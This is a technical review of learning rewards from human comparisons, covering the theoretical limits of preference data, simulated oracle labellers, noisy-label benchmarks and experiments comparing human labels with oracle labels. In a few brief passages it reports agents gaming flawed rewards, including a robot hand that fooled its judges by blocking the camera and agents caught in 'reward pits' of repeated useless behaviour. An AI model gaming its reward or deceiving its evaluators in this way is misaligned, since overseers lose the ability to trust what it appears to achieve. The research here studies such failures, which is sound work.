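Improving a language model's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 on each prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only which answer is better can always select the best model available. Training does make such trade-offs. When they trained a model with DPO, the loss ended up higher than at the start on 27 of 100 test prompts.

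Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how bad the result can be. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies learned in pretraining, together with a rule that assigns prompts to strategies. They assume there are far more possible prompts than the rule can tell apart. Suppose a model can't distinguish three prompts and has to use the same strategy for all of them:

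| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is best overall, but it comes second on every prompt. If it earned only 0.1 on each prompt, for a total of 0.3, it would still come second every time, and a perfect labeller would give the same answers. The standard method in effect counts how many rivals each strategy beats, so it picks A either way. The prompts play the same part as the coin toss in the gamble. The model has to choose a strategy before it knows which case it is in, and comparisons within each case don't show how much that case matters.

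Zhao and colleagues prove that every pretrained model and every training algorithm has a bad case like this. Even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, the best achievable model can be better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem doesn't show that bad cases are common, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, or going back to check earlier steps when solving a problem, might be a common one. Backtracking is often unnecessary on a particular question but useful overall. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for a labeller on 50 questions, and it usually chose a correct answer without backtracking over a correct one with it. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people would choose the same way.

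Errors may not help here either. Suppose the probability of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. An answer worth 2 then beats one worth 1 two-thirds of the time, and an answer worth 20 beats one worth 10 just as often. We can infer ratios within a prompt from the errors, but not which prompt matters more. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case also occurs under this rule, and that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

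Whitfill and Slocum have a simpler objection, which is that labellers' error rates can be almost equal on two comparisons with very different stakes. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Real datasets also usually contain just one comparison of any two answers, so they don't record error rates for individual pairs.

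### Shifted rewards and unknown discounts

Comparisons can leave the reward undetermined even when the labeller's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. A common way to make an agent hurry is to give it a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step earns +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. But this change doesn't affect any choice between clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues use this example to show that a learner can't determine from comparisons of partial returns whether to reach the goal or stay away from it.

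This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues' theorem that noisy comparisons of clips determine every reward. Their theorem allows clips of different lengths, and adding a constant to every step's reward changes a long clip's total more than a short one's.

The problem also occurred in practice. Knox and colleagues report that, unless they corrected for it, agents did catastrophically badly in grid worlds that ended at a goal, whether people or a program made the comparisons.

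One remedy is to make every episode last the same number of steps, so that the constant adds the same amount to each episode and doesn't affect which policy is best. This is why Christiano and colleagues could safely shift their reward model's output to an average of zero. In a task that ends at a goal, the same shift would arbitrarily determine whether the agent should hurry. Fixing the length assumes that the task still makes sense if it continues after the agent has succeeded or failed.

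Another remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode and treat the idle steps as worth zero. Suppose the agent reaches the goal on the first step of one five-step clip and then sits idle, while in another it walks for all five steps. At −1 per step, the totals are −1 and −5, so the labeller prefers the first clip. At +1 per step, they are 1 and 5, and the preference reverses. This works only if the labeller also treats the idle steps as worth zero.

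Comparing one-step clips doesn't reveal the discount factor either. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.46 now, so waiting is better. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 0.69, so taking the smaller reward is better. A labeller who judges one step at a time never compares the two delays, so no number of comparisons will reveal which factor is right, and the learner has to get it from somewhere else. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models treats each answer as a one-step clip. The discount factor makes no difference if nothing follows the answer, but it could matter in a long conversation.

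### Other ways to ask

Comparisons of lotteries would solve the gambling problem, but they require a labeller who can weigh probabilities. Comparing two distributions over whole episodes is much harder than comparing two short clips, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider it unrealistic for very long futures.

Knox and colleagues propose keeping the same clips but having the labeller compare them by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible decisions. With a prize of 11, gambling is the right decision whether the agent wins or loses, so the winning and losing clips both have zero regret and are preferred to playing safe. With a prize of 9, playing safe is preferred to both. Labellers who compare by regret therefore give different answers for the two prizes, which doesn't happen when they compare by partial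 return.

Unlimited comparisons based on regret do determine the right reward in general. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero exactly when every decision in the clip is optimal. The clips at the top of the labeller's ranking therefore show which actions are optimal in each state. This proof holds whether or not the labeller makes errors, and even if the learner doesn't know the discount factor. But it assumes that the labeller can recognise optimal decisions and ignores luck, which may not be true of people.

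A labeller who misunderstands the environment can mislead a learner that assumes regret. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot on a grid with treasure to its right. The labeller wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers clips in which it goes left. A learner that knows the grid has an edge will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

Their alternative scores a clip by its partial return plus the labeller's estimate of what will follow. The learner fits both parts, and the mistaken belief about the grid ends up in the estimate instead of the reward. They prove that this recovers a reward that ranks possible futures as the labeller does, even if the labeller's expectations are wrong. The theorem assumes that some reward function describes the labeller's preferences over whole futures, and that the labeller's way of imagining what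 comes next is consistent across clips.

Researchers can also ask labellers how much better one option is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers what they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected such judgments for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In theory, enough of these labels always lead to the best available model, provided a dollar is worth the same to labellers however much they are spending. In this study, nobody actually paid. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This is evidence that the amounts aren't random, but labellers could be consistent and still misstate how much an improvement matters.

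Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that needs only a few numerical ratings alongside the comparisons to stay within a constant factor of the best result. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons with exact preference strengths determine the reward up to a constant factor, but only on the behaviour the labeller compared. Extending the result to other behaviour requires a further assumption, such as that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

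If one clip is faster and the other is safer, a labeller might also say that neither is better. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that their labellers couldn't judge. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats "neither is better" as evidence of a conflict between goals. In its model, unlimited answers determine the sum of the goals. With two goals, they also determine each goal, apart from which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the same answers. The learner can still find the best policy for the goals weighted equally, but it can't be sure of finding the best one for somebody who cares mostly about safety.

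### Moving to a different environment

An error in the learned reward that is harmless in the conditions where the labeller judged the agent can lead to bad decisions in others. Suppose a learner correctly estimates that the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but assigns its outcomes rewards of 2 and −1 instead of 11 and −10. Both versions lead to the same decision while the odds are even. If the chance of winning falls to 45%, the real gamble is worth −0.55 and the agent should refuse it. The learned version is worth 0.35, so the agent gambles.

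Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Suppose the data depend only on how good each action is on average, counting everything that follows. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward for that action could have any average there. This applies to demonstrations, and also to comparisons by regret, because regret depends only on those averages. The gamble that pays 2 or −1 and the one that pays 11 or −10 produce the same regrets when the odds are even. Regret therefore identifies the best policy in the original environment, but not necessarily in a different one. The result assumes that an action's reward can depend on where it leads, as it does in the gamble.

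Noisy comparisons of partial returns do better, because the error rates distinguish a prize of 2 from a prize of 11. They still give no information about steps that were impossible in the original environment. If every door in a simulated house is locked, no comparison can show what a robot should do when it finds one open. The reward model will assign some reward in that case, but the value will come from how the network generalises, not from the labeller. Comparisons from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Another kind of data from the same environment may help less, since most kinds leave similar parts of the reward undetermined.

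Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest considering every reward that fits the data and choosing the policy whose worst-case loss is smallest. Most methods instead pick one reward that fits and optimise it as though it were correct. Suppose the labels show only that the gamble's prize is somewhere between 0 and 20. An agent that always gambles or always plays safe could lose up to 5 points on average compared with the best decision. An agent that decides by coin toss can lose at most 2.5. The calculation also works for a new environment whose rules are known. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, the developer has to collect more informative feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

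## What does a simulated oracle assume, and do artificial errors make it realistic?

The simulated oracle is the error-free labeller of the theorems, and it is easy to program. It picks whichever clip has the larger total ground-truth reward. Suppose the three steps of clip A earn rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and those of clip B earn 0, 1 and 1.7. The oracle picks A because its total is 3 and B's is 2.7. Research on the method uses this labeller more than any other, as Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues note in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024).

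### Why researchers use one

An oracle answers immediately and costs almost nothing. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the full labelling schedule required 6,800 comparisons per run. They assume a person labels 750 comparisons an hour, so one run would take about nine hours to label. They repeated each oracle experiment three times in nine games, so a single setup would have taken about 245 hours of human labelling. People also slow down the training loop. The oracle labelled new clips after every round of training, while human labellers did so about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

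An oracle also treats every algorithm alike. If two teams test their algorithms with different people, one team may get better results because its labellers were more careful. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on oracles but still want them to be a core part of any evaluation, because they make comparisons between methods cheap, fair and systematic. They also warn that the usual measure, the number of labels a method needs, can favour a method whose questions are hard for people, because an oracle answers every question with equal ease.

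Finally, researchers can use the ground-truth reward to report a numerical score, which the backflip experiment lacked. Lee and colleagues use the *normalised return*, which is the ground-truth reward earned by an agent trained on preferences divided by the reward earned by an agent trained directly on the ground truth. If the preference-trained agent earns 800 and the other earns 1,000, the normalised return is 0.8.

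### What the oracle takes for granted

An oracle experiment assumes that somebody has already written the goal as a reward function. The oracle then labels clips using that function and nearly the same rule that the learner uses to interpret the labels. Both the oracle and the reward model add up rewards over the steps of each clip, which a person may not do. The learner's rule differs only in that its Bradley-Terry formula allows for errors, and even these vanish if all the rewards are multiplied by a large enough number.

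The oracle also has access to whatever the reward function reads, such as the exact speed of a simulated robot. In the driving game Enduro, the score rises continuously with the car's speed, so two clips that look almost identical can differ by a point. Ibarz and colleagues report that their oracle preferred one clip over the other in such cases. The robot hand that fooled its human judges by blocking the camera would not fool an oracle that reads the object's position.

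The last assumption is that the final score can come from the same function as the labels. If that function measures only speed and height, a robot that limps can get full marks. Researchers often use such a function for scoring even when people supply the labels. Metcalf and colleagues trained some of their agents on crowd judgments, but scored every agent with the programmed reward that generates the oracle's labels.

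Researchers can also invent part of the "ground truth". Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of episodes from their agents, so in every game except Pong they had the oracle apply a penalty where an episode would have ended. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to resurface because the penalty was smaller than the reward it could gain from extra time shooting enemies.

These assumptions make the test circular. The researcher writes a goal, a program turns it into comparisons, the learner turns the comparisons back into a reward, and the researcher checks the result against the original. Success shows that the learner can recover a written goal, but not that people can use comparisons to specify a goal they haven't written down. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that in practice, the applications that need the method generally have no ground-truth reward, so there can be no oracle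 either.

Recovering a written goal is still an achievement, because the comparisons contain so little information about it. Ibarz and colleagues concede that an oracle makes the true reward "indirectly available to the agent", but their labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience.

A defender could also argue that an algorithm that recovers one goal should be able to recover others, because its only input is the labels, with no access to the reward function and no indication of whether a person or a program produced them. This is a good argument about the algorithm, but the method also needs labels that contain the goal. An oracle's labels contain it by construction, at least as far as comparisons can express it, but a person's labels may not.

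### Four ways to fail

When an agent trained on comparisons gets a poor score, Ibarz and colleagues see four possible causes:

- The reward model fits the labels badly.
- The agent fails to maximise the learned reward.
- The labeller makes mistakes.
- The labeller wants something different from the programmed reward.

An oracle makes no mistakes and its preferences match the programmed reward exactly, so any problems must come from the reward model or the agent. This is the best scientific reason for using one. To separate these two sources, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's own reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The points lie on a straight line if the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point. The match was reasonably good in most games, so they ruled out a badly fitted reward model as the main cause of low scores.

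Their list leaves out the problem shown by the theorems, that a reward model can fit all of an oracle's labels and still be wrong. In Seaquest, the comparisons did not capture how much more the game rewards bringing divers to the surface than shooting enemies, so fitting the labels more carefully would not have fixed the problem.

Human labels reintroduce the other two causes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. In all three games, the labels reflected goals that differed from the game's score, rather than carelessness.

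Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at random to find out how much of the gap between human and oracle labels came from carelessness. Their human labellers had made mistakes on 5–10% of pairs. Random errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Any gap that remains after adding these errors is meant to reflect what people want, but that inference holds only if people's mistakes resemble random ones.

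### Adding errors on purpose

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues turned artificial errors into a standard test. Their *noisy oracles* all start from a score for each clip,

S = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H,

where H is the number of steps in the clip and r₁ to r_H are their ground-truth rewards. The number γ represents memory. If it is below 1, the early steps count for less, as they might for someone who mostly remembers how a clip ended. (The usual discount factor does the reverse.) The labeller then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the two clips' scores multiplied by a number β, which measures how consistent the labeller is. At β = 0 the labeller tosses a coin, and as β grows without limit the labeller stops making errors.

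The program labels a pair in four steps. It discards the pair if both clips have very low total reward. It labels the pair a tie if the totals are very close. Otherwise it draws a choice from the formula and, with some small probability, reverses it. The perfect oracle has no thresholds or reversals, weights every step of a clip equally, and has an infinite β. Each noisy oracle changes one of these settings. The table shows how the oracles label a pair in which clip A has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and clip B has rewards of 0, 1 and 1.7.

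| Labeller | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | Nothing | A |
| Random choice | β = 1 | A 57% of the time, B 43% |
| Flips | Reverses 10% of choices | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Short memory | γ = 0.9 | B |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold | A |
| Ties | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Tie |

With short memory, the weights on the three steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Clip A scores 1.62 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.52, and clip B scores 0 + 0.9 + 1.7 = 2.6. The labeller picks B because A's best step came first, where the weight is lowest.

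The thresholds change during training. Each is a tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a period as long as the clip. The table assumes an average of 4, so the threshold is 0.4. The totals of 3 and 2.7 are too high to skip, but they differ by only 0.3, so they count as a tie. Earlier in training, when the policy might have earned only 2, the threshold would have been 0.2 and the same labeller would have picked A.

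These labellers depart from the perfect oracle in different ways. The random-choice labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so its errors are the ones the reward model already allows for. If A's reward were higher by 10, this labeller would pick B about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the labeller with flips would pick B one time in ten. The random-choice labeller's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. If we multiply all the rewards in the example by ten, it picks A 95% of the time instead of 57%, although the behaviour being compared is the same.

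Short memory isn't noise at all. The labeller gives the same answer to this pair every time, so collecting more labels won't correct it.

### Which errors do the most harm?

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four simulated tasks, two with walking robots and two with a robot arm that handles objects. One algorithm was a newer version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before it receives any labels, and rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. They ran each combination ten times and reported the average of the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers.

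Wrong labels did the most harm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect oracle and from the labellers that skip pairs or declare ties, but they often did badly with random choice or flipped labels. Lee and colleagues added the 10% correction from Christiano and colleagues' loss to PEBBLE on a walking task with flipped labels, but the gains were marginal.

A less expected result was that agents on Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, learned more from a labeller that skipped pairs or declared ties than from the perfect oracle. A likely reason is that the oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and its label is the same as it would be if the gap were large. A tie at least shows that the clips' total rewards are close. This fits Ibarz and colleagues' result in Enduro, where the reward model never learned to reproduce the oracle's choices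 between near-identical clips, but the agent still learned to play well.

But the advantage of ties and skips may depend on the algorithm. In later tests in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), PEBBLE averaged 620 on Quadruped with the perfect oracle, 743 with ties and 776 with skips. A different algorithm, MRN, did slightly worse with ties and skips than with perfect labels. Each combination had only five runs, and the results varied a great deal from run to run.

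Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated labellers may not match any real person, and suggest combining several kinds of error. Even so, their benchmark has become a common way to make oracle experiments look more realistic, and many researchers have designed algorithms to cope with the errors it simulates.

### Filtering out wrong labels

*RIME*, one of the best-known of these algorithms, relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. So if a partly trained reward model gives a label a very low probability, the label is probably wrong.

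Suppose the reward model's cross-entropy loss is at most 0.1 on every correct label, so that it gives each one a probability of at least 0.905. If one of those labels is reversed, its probability becomes at most 0.095 and its loss at least 2.35. A threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 would then separate the correct labels from the reversed ones.

In practice, the program cannot directly identify the correct labels. It sets its threshold at the largest loss among the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update, plus an allowance that shrinks during training, since a correct label for unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. It trains on labels below the threshold and reverses those with a loss above 6.9, to which the reward model assigned a probability below 0.001, before training on them too. It leaves out the labels in between.

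The filter works well against random flips. With 30% of labels wrong on the Walker task, RIME earned an average of 741, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on. But it needs a lot of labels. Those results took 1,000 comparisons, and RIME earned only 493 when it had 500 comparisons. A task with a hammer took 80,000 comparisons per run at the same error rate. At 750 an hour, a person would need more than 100 hours to label a single run.

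Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of the one-legged Hopper, telling them only that the goal was to do backflips. The students disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, which the paper reports as their error rate. RIME still learned to do repeated backflips from 100 of the students' comparisons, and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

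The errors in these labels were probably not 40% random reversals, like the artificial kind. If a program reverses 40% of an oracle's answers at random, 100 answers carry about as much information as three without errors, which is hardly enough to pick out a backflip. The students probably disagreed with the reward mostly on close pairs, or had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the programmer's. The second explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's hand-written reward had produced the less elegant backflip. A disagreement rate includes both the labeller's mistakes and cases where the labeller wanted something different, so a benchmark that copies only the rate treats every disagreement as a mistake.

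### Errors that depend on the clips

People are more likely to slip on some pairs than on others. Two clips may be nearly identical, or the decisive detail may be a ball that is barely visible. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model this by letting the chance of a reversed label depend on the pair. If N(A, B) is that chance and p is the probability that the oracle picks A, the noisy labeller picks A with probability

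p(1 − N(A, B)) + (1 − p)N(A, B).

The flips in *B-Pref* are the special case in which N is the same for every pair. Li and colleagues tried several alternatives, such as making errors more likely when two clips are similar, when they differ greatly in the forces at the robot's joints, or when the reward model predicts nearly equal totals for them. They also combined some of these. They then trained RIME on the resulting labels, with five runs for each combination. The table gives the average return on three tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong.

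| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Where the reward model predicts close totals | 498 | 182 | 195 |

The same error rate can therefore have very different effects. Errors tied to the clips did more harm than random ones on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but less on Walker. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations often above 100, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. When only 10% of labels were wrong, errors tied to the clips were harder to learn from than random ones in 83% of cases.

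Similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so it makes sense that preferring the wrong one sometimes doesn't mislead the learner much. Errors are harder to filter when the reward model predicts close totals for the two clips. If it gives each clip about an even chance of being preferred, a wrong label has a loss of only about 0.69. In the earlier example, where the threshold could be as high as 2.35, the filter would keep that label.

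Methods with no filter often did better. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three such methods, including PEBBLE, and RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. An algorithm that copes with one kind of artificial error may have been fitted to it, much as an agent can be fitted to a flawed reward.

They also found errors of this kind in vision-language models used as labellers in CartPole, where the task is to keep a pole upright. The smallest model disagreed with the ground truth on 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images, yet the agent still learned, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of random flips. A larger model got only 7% of its labels wrong, but the agent did worse with those labels (−158) than with random flips at the same rate (−22). The error rate alone was therefore a poor guide to how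 well the agent would do, although the larger model's result comes from a single run.

These experiments show that it matters where errors occur, but they don't show where people make them. Li and colleagues leave that to future user studies. Some of their labellers are also unlikely models of a person, because making mistakes where the reward model is least certain would require knowing its predictions, which no human labeller sees. Such labellers are still a demanding stress test for an algorithm.

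### What added noise can't supply

Every noisy oracle first adds up the ground-truth reward, and the program then changes the answer. If the changes are random flips, enough labels will cancel them out, because the better clip still wins more often, and the learner ends up with roughly the goal that the programmer wrote. This noise cannot produce a labeller who thinks that dying in Montezuma's Revenge is bad when dying doesn't affect the game's score.

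People may also judge a step by what came before it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to collect a key before it enters a treasure zone. Entering the zone is worth something only if the agent has the key, so a reward based only on the agent's current position can't be right. Short memory in *B-Pref* doesn't capture this, because it changes how much each step counts but leaves the step's value fixed.

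In simple test problems, a reward model that scored each step separately failed when the right score depended on earlier steps, while one with a memory succeeded. Early and colleagues suggest that a person's mood could have the same role as the key in these problems. But they also tested this idea with oracles, so they had to write the hidden rule themselves. They note that, unlike people, their oracle gives exact totals instead of comparisons, labels everything, and makes no errors. They chose to study errors because adding noise was already an established way to make oracle experiments more realistic.

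Human labellers also differ from a simulated oracle in ways that develop as they work. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that labellers get tired or distracted, and may answer the same question differently depending on what they have just seen. Some keep choosing the same option to finish quickly. A labeller who has misunderstood the task may consistently answer a different question from the one asked. People also answer at their own pace, and one training run by Christiano and colleagues went wrong after a labeller departed from the usual schedule.

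A programmer could imitate some of this, for instance by raising the error rate after every hundred labels, but it is hard to know what numbers to use. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how fatigue or distraction affects labels for reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues say that the gap between the errors in *B-Pref* and those of real people needs more investigation. They take success with several simulated labellers as a sign that a method will probably work with people, which is reasonable only if at least one of those labellers makes roughly the same kinds of errors as people.

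Researchers can also simulate people who want different things, but they have to specify what each person wants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, simulated 30 users who rated clips of walking robots as good or bad. For two of the robots, each user's rating was a weighted average of three programmed measures: how stable the robot's posture was, how straight it moved and how closely it kept to a target speed. To make the users "more closely resemble real humans", the researchers added the errors from *B-Pref*, which changed 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another. They then used each user's own weights and the same three measures to calculate how satisfied that user was with the trained robots. The experiment can show whether an algorithm serves users with conflicting priorities, but no amount of added error could simulate a user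 who cared about something else, such as whether the robot's gait looked frightening.

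## How do agents trained on human labels compare with agents trained on oracle labels?

Researchers can find out what an oracle leaves out by comparing an agent trained on its labels with one trained on human labels. They have done this only a few times. The agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on oracle labels or somewhat worse, and occasionally did better.

Nearly all of these comparisons measure success with the programmed reward, which also generated the oracle's labels. People therefore look like worse teachers than the oracle if they want the agent to do something other than what that reward favours.

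### Robots and Atari games

For each of their eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle comparisons. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons worked about as well as 350 to 700 oracle comparisons.

The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned considerably better from human labels than from oracle labels. The researchers had told the labellers to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this helped more than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright. The advantage therefore came from the researchers' instructions, and an oracle with a better bonus might have worked as well.

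A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the programmed one, even when no person provides the labels. Robots trained with 1,400 oracle labels did slightly better than robots trained directly on the programmed reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later.

On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 oracle labels. They were often comparable to 3,300 oracle labels. The worst result was in Q\*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

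In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than both the agent trained on oracle labels and the one trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little success to learn from, but the human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

This advantage seems to have depended on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues later used a different algorithm, and their Enduro agent scored about 1,600 with oracle labels alone, compared with 0 in the 2017 experiments. People's hints were valuable in 2017 because the first algorithm was bad at discovering how to overtake on its own.

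The main weakness of the 2017 comparison is that each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. One lucky or unlucky run could account for some of the differences. Also, because time was short, an author rather than an outsider labelled two of the robot tasks.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison in nine Atari games, with agents that had first learned from an expert's demonstrations. Their labellers were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who provided up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Human labels produced better agents than oracle labels only in Beamrider. In most games the results were similar, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge the agents trained on human labels were clearly worse. These were the games in which the labellers had given hitting the ball or staying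 alive more weight than it had in the score. Labelling mistakes also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge.

Results on Q\*bert were better this time. Human labellers still missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over stretches of 1,000 steps the learned reward matched the game's score well. Labellers can apparently miss a lot of detail in single clips without making the learned reward much worse.

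The experiment put the human labels at a disadvantage. People labelled new clips much less often than the oracle did, so their agents spent longer training on an out-of-date reward model. When the researchers plotted learned rewards against game scores, they used the best of three oracle runs but had only one human run. The oracle's reward models were also trained on extra automatic labels marking the expert's play as better than the agent's. Such labels improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so the plots probably make the human labels look worse than they were in that game.

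### Hints that help and hints that trap

The Enduro labellers were *shaping* the reward, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. People often do this without being asked, but an oracle does it only if the programmer has already built it into the reward function.

Ibarz and colleagues thought shaping might give people an advantage in games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The labels showed that people tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But this led to what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same useless behaviour.

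The hiker who earns a bonus for climbing shows how this can happen. Without the matching penalty for descending, the hiker's best plan is to walk up and down the same slope for ever. Similarly, a labeller who prefers a clip of the character walking towards a ladder is rewarding movement towards it. Unless other labels create an equal penalty for walking away, the agent can collect that reward again and again by going back and forth. The labeller is unlikely to notice, because a 1.7-second clip doesn't show whether the character has already been to the ladder 20 times.

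The upright bonus for Ant carries less of this risk, because the robot can stay upright indefinitely and still run well. Rewarding progress towards a place is riskier, because the agent can undo that progress and earn the reward again.

### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They used standing, walking and running tasks for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgments.

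Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 100 labels every 20,000 steps, with the last batch at step 190,000. The researchers collected 200 labelled pairs for each batch and repeated the training with ten different random selections from them, so the human results don't depend on a single run.

The first batch of clips allows the cleanest comparison. The robots had explored without any reward up to that point, so people and the oracle could label the same clips. After that, the labels changed each agent's behaviour, which determined the clips that came next.

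The table gives normalised returns, so a score of 1 would match an agent trained directly on the programmed reward.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first batch only | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Until the last batch | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last batch | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
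| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Early in training, human labels gave better results than oracle labels in all three tasks. The researchers measured this after only 20,000 further steps of training, and the comparison agent had trained no longer than that. The figure of 1.01 for running therefore means that the two agents had made equal progress after little training.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute this early advantage to ties. The oracle labelled no pairs as ties in the first batch, because two clips almost never have exactly the same total reward. People often labelled pairs as ties, and most of their preferences were weak. The explanation is plausible, since ties had also helped in Lee and colleagues' tests on Quadruped. If it is correct, researchers could get some of the same benefit by having the oracle label more pairs as ties.

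In that first batch, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Ties always count as mismatches, so people contradicted the oracle less often than these figures suggest. The labels differed most on running, but the two agents' returns were closest there, so similar results didn't require closely matching labels.

Agreement among the human labellers did not predict good results either. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first batch to 0.45 in the last. Yet human labels lost their early advantage by the end.

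The researchers also tried training on only the 100 pairs from the first batch on which people agreed most. This gave returns of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random 100. For running it gave 1.08 instead of 1.01, a difference small enough to be chance. The 100 pairs with the least agreement did worst on every task. Filtering didn't help, probably because people agree on the obvious cases, so a dataset of agreed pairs contains few close calls. The comparison was also fairly coarse, because only 173 pairs were usable and 27 were therefore in both the most-agreed and the least-agreed set.

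### Why did people fall behind?

After the last batch, the agents trained on oracle labels pulled ahead, especially in standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. Two clips of a robot standing fairly well may look the same to a person, but the oracle can still measure which one earns more reward.

The rise in agreement doesn't fit this explanation well, because people should have agreed less if the clips had become harder to tell apart. The researchers say the higher agreement suggests the choices were getting easier.

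Careless mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because a majority vote removes most of them. If each of 50 people independently picks the better clip 70% of the time, the majority picks it more than 99% of the time. Most projects can afford only a single labeller, so these mistakes would remain in their labels.

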